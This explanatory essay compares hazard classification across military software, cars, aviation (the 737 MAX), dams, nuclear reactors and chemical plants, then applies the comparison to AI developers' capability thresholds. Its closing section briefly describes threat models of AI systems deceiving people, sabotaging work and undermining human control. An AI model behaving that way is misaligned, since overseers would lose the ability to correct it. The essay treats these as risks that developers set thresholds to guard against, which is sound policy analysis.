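MIL-STD-882E combines severity with how much control the software has over the hardware. Together, these give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

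| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can step in safely in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs operators, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
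| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One assessor called the bomb-disposal robot's battery fires critical, and another, thinking of the soldiers upstairs, called them catastrophic. If software alone decides when to stop charging, that software counts as autonomous and the index is 1 for either severity, so the disagreement makes no difference.

If the designers add a heat-sensitive switch that cuts the current independently and has time to act, the software becomes semi-autonomous. For a catastrophic hazard the index is still 1, and the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. For a critical hazard the index is 2, and the team can leave out the code analysis. The team therefore has to analyse the charging code for safety only if the assessor considered the soldiers upstairs when rating the severity.

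A programme can leave out tasks required at index 1, but the manager must then record the software's contribution as a high risk and either pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk. If the team completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the original hazard, as Smith (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing for defence engineers. Likelihood therefore comes back into the assessment at the end of the process, as a judgment informed by the team's findings.

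Likelihood also shapes the table, although the table contains no probabilities and the Department of Defense insists that it is not an assessment of risk. Software with several independent safeguards is held to less demanding requirements because its errors are less likely to hurt anyone.

### How cars mix in exposure and control

The carmakers' standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, makes this mixture explicit. It gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. To set the level, engineers rate the severity of the injuries from S0 to S3. They also rate exposure from E0 to E4, based on how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability from C0 to C3, based on how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. They don't include the probability of the fault itself.

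The highest rating on all three scales gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough. For example, a fault that locks the steering at speed could kill people (S3) in an everyday situation (E4), and few drivers could do anything about it (C3), so the steering software needs ASIL D. If the fault could happen only in a very rare situation (E1), the level would drop three steps to ASIL A, and the carmaker could use a much lighter process even though the crash would be just as deadly. Under DO-178C, by contrast, the level follows from the class of the failure condition, with no separate reduction for rare situations.

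Controllability can make almost as much difference. The level falls from D to C if at least 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and to B if at least 99 per cent could. This directs effort to the faults most likely to hurt someone, but it also gives carmakers a reason to overestimate how many drivers could avoid the harm.

Some defence engineers want to apply the car standard to military systems, on the grounds that MIL-STD-882E gives little detail about which safeguards suit which level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to do this.

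### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has no separate scale for controllability, but manufacturers can assume that the crew will notice and correct a problem, which can put a failure in a lower severity class. Boeing made this assumption for the 737 MAX. The plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

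MCAS activated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and either of two sensors reported too steep an angle. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still reported too steep an angle. False readings from one sensor repeatedly activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

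According to the US accident investigator's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

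The guidance also affected how quickly Boeing expected pilots to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traces this expectation to instructions for test pilots, which often allow one second to recognise a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

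The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. On the two flights that crashed, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but with a simpler emergency. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the two flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these effects at once.

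Boeing classed the unwanted activation as major rather than catastrophic, which loosened the requirements. The FAA's probability limit for a major failure condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and a major condition does not always need the detailed analysis required for the higher classes. The rule that no single failure may cause the condition applies only to catastrophic ones, so a function that could repeatedly push the nose down was able to depend on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classed the unwanted activation as catastrophic, this design would have broken the rule, however reliable the sensor was.

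Boeing put one MCAS failure condition in the hazardous class, which has a probability limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet this limit, the company multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly. The system's own failure probability therefore only had to be 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way to show that a system is safe enough.

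During certification, Boeing also extended MCAS, which it had first developed for high speeds, to low speeds. Pilots assessed the change in a simulator in 2016, and Boeing left the hazard classes unchanged. The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the function evolved, and had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent to the FAA. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

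The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and develop better methods for checking how pilots respond.

The assumptions had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, eventually cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power too, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The power seems to have been on again shortly before the crash. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a safe recovery was far from certain.

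Boeing's mistake was in the severity classification, which engineers usually find harder to fudge than likelihood. The classification depended on how likely pilots were to save the aircraft, and Boeing's assumptions in effect set that likelihood at 100 per cent. A more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected the classification.

The FAA's 2024 circular only partly closes this gap. Manufacturers must verify that crews will recognise a fault and can respond in time, with help from pilots and human-factors specialists, and must consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. But the FAA still doesn't think anyone can reliably estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may still assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

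## Designing against a fixed worst case

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) sort US dams by the harm their failure would do. Engineers choosing the class have to ignore any chance that people downstream would evacuate in time, because the agency does not want emergency plans to replace proper design, construction and maintenance. Airliner makers, by contrast, may assume that pilots will react well in an emergency.

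### Dams and the people below them

A dam has high hazard potential if its failure would probably kill at least one person. Its hazard potential is significant if failure would probably kill nobody but could damage property or the environment or cut off essential services. It is low if the losses would fall mostly on the owner.

A dam's condition does not affect its hazard class, so a well-kept dam above a school is high hazard and a crumbling one above empty pasture is low hazard. Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*, a page from the state's dam regulator, states that the class does not indicate how likely a dam is to fail.

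Likelihood still affects which deaths engineers count. They leave out the occasional walker or angler downstream, and consider only realistic dam failures. They must assess a failure on a dry day and one during a flood, and use the worse result. They also count only the harm that the failure adds. If a river in flood has already put a street under four metres of water, a dam failure that adds ten centimetres may cause no additional deaths.

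FEMA lets each regulator set the requirements for each hazard class, but expects the design criteria to get stricter as the potential harm grows. Its 2013 guide to design floods recommends that a low-hazard dam be able to pass a flood with a 1 per cent chance in any year, and a significant-hazard dam a flood with a 0.1 per cent chance. For high-hazard dams, the guide uses the probable maximum flood, which is defined as the largest that could reasonably occur at the site rather than by an annual probability.

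Suppose a farmer owns an earth dam whose spillway can just carry the 1 per cent flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. Over 50 years, the chance of a larger flood is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. That may be tolerable if the water would ruin only the farmer's fields. Then a developer builds thirty houses two kilometres downstream. The dam is no more likely to fail, but it is now high hazard, and the farmer may have to build a spillway several times larger.

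Dam engineers call this "hazard creep". *Hazard Potential Classification*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, gives Equalizer Dam as an example of a dam whose class was affected by downstream building. FEMA wants regulators to review every dam's class at least every five years to catch such changes. The stricter requirement makes sense, because a 40 per cent chance of drowning thirty households is intolerable, but the farmer can end up paying for it when the developer's decision made it necessary.

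### The largest possible storm

To calculate the probable maximum flood, engineers start with the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and time. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how engineers estimate this depth.

They begin with a catalogue of extreme storms, some of which people measured with whatever they had. The record of 780 mm in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942 comes from a mason jar, and another record comes from a cattle trough in Texas. Engineers decide which of these storms could have struck their own river basin. They then scale up the rainfall to allow for the dampest air that could have fed the storm. If a storm dropped 500 mm from air holding 60 mm of water, and the air there could hold 75 mm, the adjusted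 figure is

500 × 75/60 = 625 mm.

After a further correction for mountains, they work out how much of this rain would reach the reservoir and how fast.

The National Academies' committee found problems throughout this method. Nobody has made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded some of the estimates. Neither models nor observations support the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to moisture. The estimates for much of the eastern United States depend on engineers' judgment about how far to move the Smethport storm. The method also has no procedure for accounting for climate change or statistical uncertainty.

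The committee roughly estimated that the yearly chance of exceeding the current figures is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Two dams that both meet the "maximum" standard could therefore differ in safety by a factor of 1,000. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a storm that destroyed it, the expected number of failures would be

16,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.6 a year.

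The committee rounds this to two and thinks society would probably not accept it. At 1 in 10 million, there would be one failure in about 600 years.

It therefore recommends redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in the climate of a stated period. This would replace a worst-case rule with one based on a permitted probability. The committee asks federal and state agencies to choose that probability, because society should decide how much risk is acceptable.

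Estimating such a probability is difficult too. Rainfall records go back between ten and a few hundred years, while these storms come once in 10,000 years or much less often. The committee wants scientists to simulate very large numbers of storms with detailed climate models, and expects this to be feasible within a decade. Small, short storms are the hardest to model. They matter most in small catchments, and half of the country's high-hazard dams have catchments of less than 20 square kilometres.

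The old standard could still produce good dams. The National Academies call it a successful engineering standard, and a spillway can be large enough even if the theory used to size it is wrong.

The replacement will take years. According to McCormick's *National PMP Updating* (2024), state dam officials and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) scheduled a progress report for a conference in September 2024. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates*, the engineering firm GZA expects NOAA's first new figures in June 2030 at the earliest, and only if the work is fully funded.

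### Reactor sites and credible accidents

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US reactors until 1975, also began with the consequences. Its 1962 siting rule required companies to assume that much of a reactor's core had melted. Under the accompanying guidance, they also assumed that all of the radioactive noble gases, such as xenon, and half of the iodine escaped from the fuel into the containment building, which then leaked slowly. They had to calculate the dose to a person who stood at the site boundary for the first two hours. That dose could not exceed 25 rem to the whole body, about as much as an American gets from natural sources in eighty years, or 300 rem to the thyroid.

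A company whose reactor design exceeded these limits could buy more land or build a tighter containment, but it could not satisfy them by arguing that the accident was improbable. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept this structure. Its *Proposed Basic Reactor Siting Criteria* require acceptable consequences for a person at the boundary after a postulated accident. The dose limits may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to reconsider the model behind its radiation limits, which assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm.

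The assumed accident was severe, but it left the containment building intact. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), recounts how experts reviewing two large new reactors in 1966 realised that a molten core might break through the containment. An AEC task force endorsed making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The worst case now depended on a claim about likelihood that nobody had a good way to check.

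Attempts to calculate such probabilities had gone badly. For a 1965 study, one group of analysts concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, while another put the chance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. General Electric later claimed the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it needed to was less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

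In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected to dividing accidents into credible ones, which designers must prepare for, and incredible ones, which they may ignore. He thought there was no logical place to draw the line. An accident that sounds incredible can be a combination of ordinary faults, such as a worn part and a broken gauge.

Farmer proposed to consider the full range of accidents and limit the frequency of each according to its size. He drew a line on a graph of frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and any accident above the line was unacceptable. An illustrative line of this kind is

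maximum yearly frequency = 10⁻³ × (1,000/C)^1.5,

where C is the release in curies, a unit of radioactivity. It permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years and one of 100,000 curies once in a million years. The larger release is 100 times as big but has to be 1,000 times as rare. Farmer made his own line steeper for large releases because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

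In *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, Beattie (1975) used the line to choose sites by assuming that a reactor complied with it and calculating the highest risk to any one neighbour. The line limits each accident separately, so a reactor with a hundred possible accidents, all just below the line, could be far more dangerous than a reactor with two. The airliner regulators dealt with the same problem by guessing how many catastrophic failure conditions an aircraft has.

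### The small leaks at Three Mile Island

Reactor designers had meanwhile concentrated on one accident, in which the largest cooling pipe breaks and the water rushes out. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tested whether this was the main danger. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, led about 60 people who spent three years estimating how accidents could develop at two new plants.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, had expected one in a million when he began. Large pipe breaks accounted for only about a tenth of the total. Most of it came from small leaks and transients, which are events that force a reactor to shut down, such as losing power from the grid. Fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so a transient can melt the core if the remaining cooling systems fail.

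One of the study's calculations shows how ordinary these accidents could be. At one of the plants, the grid connection failed about once in five years. The backup system that supplied cooling water would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and one time in five the operators would not get grid power back within about an hour. The yearly chance of all three was

0.2 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶.

This sequence alone was about as likely to melt the core as all large pipe breaks together.

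Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, flawed calculations and misleading comparisons with other dangers, and the NRC partly withdrew its support in January 1979. Two months later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then failed to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The accident began with a transient and became a small leak, the two kinds of event the study had singled out.

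Wellock considers the study vindicated. The accident supports its ranking of causes, but gives less support to its overall probability. US commercial reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by then. At the study's best estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2 per cent. At its upper bound of 3 per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance was about 13 per cent. The best estimate may well have been too low.

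The Three Mile Island accident contradicts the European land-use planners' assumption that protecting against the worst accident also protects against every smaller one. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and low-pressure pumps can flood the core. A small leak can leave the pressure too high for those pumps, and it develops slowly enough for people to intervene and therefore to make mistakes. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, criticised the industry's preoccupation with large breaks for this reason.

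Regulators and designers then changed what they studied. *New Trends in Safety Design and Analysis*, a conference paper written after the accident, predicted that plant designers, operator trainers and the writers of emergency procedures would pay much closer attention to transients and small leaks.

### Two accidents for every chemical plant

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse both a worst-case release and a more likely one. The rule defines the worst case as the release that would carry a harmful concentration the greatest distance under prescribed conditions (text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, 2022).

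For the ammonia tank above the village, the company would have to assume that all 60 tonnes escaped in ten minutes, on a still night with a wind of 1.5 metres per second. It could allow for a wall, which works by itself, but not for a valve that needs electricity or a person to close it. The American rule doesn't let the company dismiss this accident as not credible, as the expert panel in the earlier example did. EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* states that companies do not have to give a cause and that the cause would not affect the analysis.

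The company must also analyse an alternative release that is more likely than the worst case and would still reach people off the site, if any such release exists. J. J. Keller gives a leak from a transfer hose as one example. For this analysis, the company can assume typical weather and include the effect of safety equipment that it expects to work. A plant with three toxic chemicals and two flammable ones has to report at least two worst cases, one toxic and one flammable. It also has to report at least four alternatives, because each toxic chemical needs its own and the flammable ones can share one.

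Every company calculates the worst case from the same assumptions, so it is easy to compare between plants and hard for a company to argue for a smaller one. The worst case also helps decide how much regulation a plant faces. A plant can qualify for lighter requirements if no homes or public places lie within the worst-case distance and it has a clean five-year record. But a fire brigade that prepared only for the loss of the whole tank might plan to evacuate the valley and never practise closing off a leaking hose. The alternative analysis gives the brigade a more probable accident to prepare for.

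The rule requires the company to calculate and report the worst case, but not to ensure that the neighbours could survive it. Calculating and reporting is much cheaper than moving a tank. The test for the alternative scenario is also weak. Almost any accident is more likely than losing a tank's entire contents in ten minutes under the worst weather, so a company could satisfy the test by describing a leak that barely crosses the fence.

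### The wave at Fukushima

Planning for a second, likelier scenario would not have protected the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, because the tsunami that hit it was far higher than the one it was designed for. When its owner, TEPCO, applied to build it in the 1960s, engineers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that had reached the area in 1960. TEPCO later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011 the water rose to about 14 or 15 metres around the reactor buildings, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. It flooded pumps, generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

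In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used an official earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Geologists had also found sand that a great tsunami in 869 had left along the coast to the north. If such waves occur about once every 1,000 years, a plant that runs for forty years has a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one.

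The Reactor Safety Study, which covered only American plants, had made a related mistake. It judged that floods and tidal waves were unlikely to add much to the danger because designers already had to allow for them. That reasoning holds only if the designers allowed for a large enough wave.

Planning failed for different reasons at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, planners had prepared for a severe enough accident, a large pipe break, but focusing on it drew attention away from small leaks. Planning for an even larger break would not have helped the operators. At Fukushima, engineers prepared for a tsunami but underestimated its size, and better training for small leaks would not have kept the generators from flooding.

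A fixed worst case also creates a sharp boundary. A plant designed to withstand a 6-metre wave may be nearly as safe against a 7-metre one, or it may lose all its electricity at once. Engineers who study only the 6-metre wave won't know which of these would happen.

### Margins and layers

Defenders of fixed worst cases reply that designers never relied on them alone. Designers also add margins and build several layers of protection, so that one can work when another fails. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, made this argument in the 1960s when General Electric wanted to relax the requirements for containment buildings in exchange for more reliable emergency cooling. Beck wanted independent defences of different kinds, so that they would not all depend on the same prediction of how an accident would unfold.

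Designing for a fixed worst case can also protect people from accidents the designers did not plan for. Engineers designed the containment building at Three Mile Island to withstand a large pipe break, but it also kept in most of the radioactivity from an accident that began with a stuck valve. Hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside and raised the pressure to about half of the building's design pressure.

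At Fukushima, many of the safety layers failed together because the same water reached them. One backup generator at reactor 6 stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave destroyed. It kept running and supplied both reactor 5 and reactor 6, and neither melted. Extra generators in the same basement as the others would have flooded too. Aviation's single-failure rule also guards against one cause disabling several protections together.

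In 2019 the NRC adopted a general requirement instead of naming a new worst case. US nuclear plants must be able to keep their fuel cool after losing all alternating-current power, whatever the cause, so they keep portable pumps and generators. This equipment protects against floods, fires and events that nobody has listed, provided that it survives them and workers can connect it in time.

Safety margins are harder to rely on when nobody knows how large they are. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), warn that cautious upper estimates can lead to poor choices between options if some estimates are more cautious than others. For example, a state with enough money to enlarge one spillway might have two dams built for the probable maximum flood. The yearly chance of a larger flood might be 1 in 10,000 at one dam and 1 in 10 million at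 the other. Because both dams meet the same standard, the state could easily spend the money on the wrong one.

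## Translating a harm threshold into an AI capability threshold

An AI developer can't count a model's victims before releasing it, whereas engineers can count the people who live below a dam before they build it. The number of victims depends on who uses the model, what else those people can get hold of and whether anyone stops them, and nobody could safely run an experiment to measure it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the path to a catastrophe as often extremely complex, with many elements outside the model.

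Developers can, however, test what a model can do. The large developers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to an ability they can measure.

### Working backwards from the harm

Meta applies this reasoning to fraud, among other harms. The harm is a large financial loss from long-running scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust before asking for money. Meta's experts write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to the harm, from choosing victims to moving the money. They then look for the steps that limit criminals today. Scam gangs need people to run accounts and move money by hand. An AI system that could manage tens of thousands of realistic accounts, or launder funds without triggering banks' checks, would remove that limit. Meta's testers design an evaluation for each such ability and decide what score would count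 as dangerous.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same order. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them, and calls that set a Critical Capability Level.

The method leaves out harms that nobody knows how to test for, however severe they are. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. It keeps nuclear weapons in a lower category for further research, explaining that much of the necessary information is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, obstacles that make a nuclear attack less likely without making it less severe.

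### An invented attack

Suppose that 20 groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill more than 50 people. Each group has to obtain materials, do some difficult technical work and carry out the attack before the police catch it. One group in five gets the materials, one in 100 of those succeeds at the technical work, and half of the remainder carry out the attack. Each group's chance of success is

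0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001,

so there are 0.02 successful attacks a year, or about one in 50 years.

Suppose that an AI model raises the success rate for the technical work from one in 100 to one in ten. Successful attacks then average 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the model's help also encourages another 20 groups to try, the rate doubles to one every two and a half years.

A model that gave perfect help with the technical work would multiply the number of attacks by 100. One that got materials for every group would multiply it by five, and one that helped every group evade the police would only double it. This is why developers look for the step that currently stops most attackers.

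None of these figures tells a developer where to set the capability threshold. The attack exceeds a harm threshold of 50 deaths with or without the model, and any source of technical knowledge makes it slightly more likely, including a university library. Someone has to decide how large an increase is too large. If the model raises the technical success rate from 0.01 to q, and the number of groups stays at 20, the number of extra attacks each year is

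20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × (q − 0.01) = 2 × (q − 0.01).

With the harm threshold fixed at 50 deaths, a society that would accept at most one extra attack in 100 years would have to set the capability threshold at a success rate of 1.5 per cent. If it would accept one extra attack in ten years, it could set the capability threshold at 6 per cent.

A company that doesn't name an acceptable increase still implies one when it sets a threshold. A threshold of 10 per cent, for example, would mean accepting almost one extra attack every five years from a model just below it.

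The choice also affects whether anyone could test for the ability. In a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 6 per cent success rate from a 1 per cent one, at the usual level of statistical significance. To tell 1.5 per cent from 1 per cent, they would need about 7,700 in each group. In either case, they couldn't let participants build a real weapon, so developers rely on substitutes, such as exam-style questions, harmless practical tasks and experts who try to misuse the model, and have to guess how scores on these relate to q.

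### Weapons for novices and weapons for experts

The main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in whom the model would help and what baseline the developer uses for comparison.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it | No baseline given |
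| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Enable novices to create known threats | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human help | No separate baseline |
| Google, Tracked | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | A world without generative AI |
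| Google, Critical | Help the same groups enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, High | Contribute substantially, once released, to any of the company's threat scenarios | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Meta, Critical | Contribute substantially while still in development, or uniquely enable a scenario in a way that safeguards can't prevent | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

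AI that helps novices mostly makes attacks more frequent. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known chemical and biological agents. AI that helps experts can make the worst possible attack more severe. At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned about a new agent that spreads easily and could kill millions.

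Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets its threshold for novel weapons by working backwards from a harm to a capability. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who could design such a weapon, and Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds of them. The dangerous capability is therefore the ability to replace one of these people. Anthropic considers whether the model would let a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities do the whole job without recruiting a top specialist.

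The threshold's COVID-19 benchmark would also seem to exclude a new chemical weapon that could kill 5,000 people, even though such a weapon would exceed both of OpenAI's harm thresholds.

Google DeepMind separates its Critical and Tracked Capability Levels by severity. It says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added the Tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It doesn't give a number of deaths for "significant" or "severe". Its description of the Critical level also refers to "expected harm". If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, and it isn't clear whether "severe scale" describes the million or the thousand.

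Meta defines its outcomes by the kind of weapon and the skill of the attacker. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Another is the development of biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled groups. Meta describes a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, without putting a number on the harm.

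Even where a company gives figures for harm, they may have little influence on its capability thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three risk tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 have the same wording as the High and Critical levels, respectively, in the company's Preparedness Framework. But the Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework covers incidents with thousands. A model that can help a novice make a known weapon might contribute to an attack of either size, so using one capability threshold for both may be reasonable. Still, the shared wording suggests that OpenAI did not calculate the threshold from either number.

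### Cyberattacks and loss of control

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks describes a model that removes a bottleneck to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

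One model has already reached the Critical level. In August 2026, while still unsure whether its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Astra's ability was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did not first have to show that anyone was likely to use the model to cause severe harm.

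The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the policy in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another version of the framework. A developer that works backwards from a harm can therefore set a clear threshold years before anyone knows what to do when a model crosses it.

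Meta publishes more exact cut-offs for its cyber tests. It starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk from such attacks as moderate or lower. A model doesn't have to be reliable to exceed this. If its attempts are independent, it needs to succeed only about 13 per cent of the time, because

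1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

Meta provisionally rates any model that reaches 75 per cent on the simple puzzles as high risk and won't release it until Meta has run harder tests on it. One of these requires the model to break into a realistic company network and reach its objective without setting off standard alarms. Solving the puzzles is very different from causing mass casualties, but they are a sensible first filter because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing.

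Working backwards from harm to capability is much harder when the danger is that people lose control of an AI system. Such a system could cause harm in so many ways that Meta doesn't try to list them. Meta instead looks for the failure of two kinds of control, testing a model properly before release and monitoring it afterwards. It then assumes that a permanent loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, in effect setting the likelihood of harm at 100 per cent after that point. This is cautious, but it makes the threshold depend on an assumption that no test of the model can check.

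Google's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is also cautious. A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on how people use the model. A model moderately skilled at deception might be below the threshold as a public chatbot but above it as an assistant with access to its successors' training. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the speed of AI progress rather than a particular harm.

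### How likely is too likely?

Developers consider likelihood most openly after a model has crossed a capability threshold, when they have to decide whether their safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is when people use the model with its safeguards in place. Google requires that the increase in likelihood from releasing the model has come down to "an acceptable level". Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower, and may consider whether an attacker could afford the attack or obtain restricted materials.

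Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. In the invented example, a model that raised the technical success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent would make successful attacks 50 per cent more frequent, which sounds significant. But it would add only one successful attack every 100 years, which some people would call insignificant. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify whether to use the relative or the absolute increase.

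This standard is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it regardless of what its competitors do. Its first policy, in 2023, was stricter and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next capability level in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

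In its place, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which it describes as quantifying risk across all the models it has released (Anthropic, 2026). For each threat model, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. This gives likelihood a larger role than a list of required safeguards would, but the policy still contains no maximum probability.

Other companies' models create a further difficulty. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it can take into account that a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. Suppose a rival's model has already raised the technical success rate in the invented example to 10 per cent. The developer of a second model with the same ability could truthfully say that releasing it made almost no difference. If every developer reasoned this way, there would still be an attack every five years,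 and none of the later developers would consider themselves responsible.

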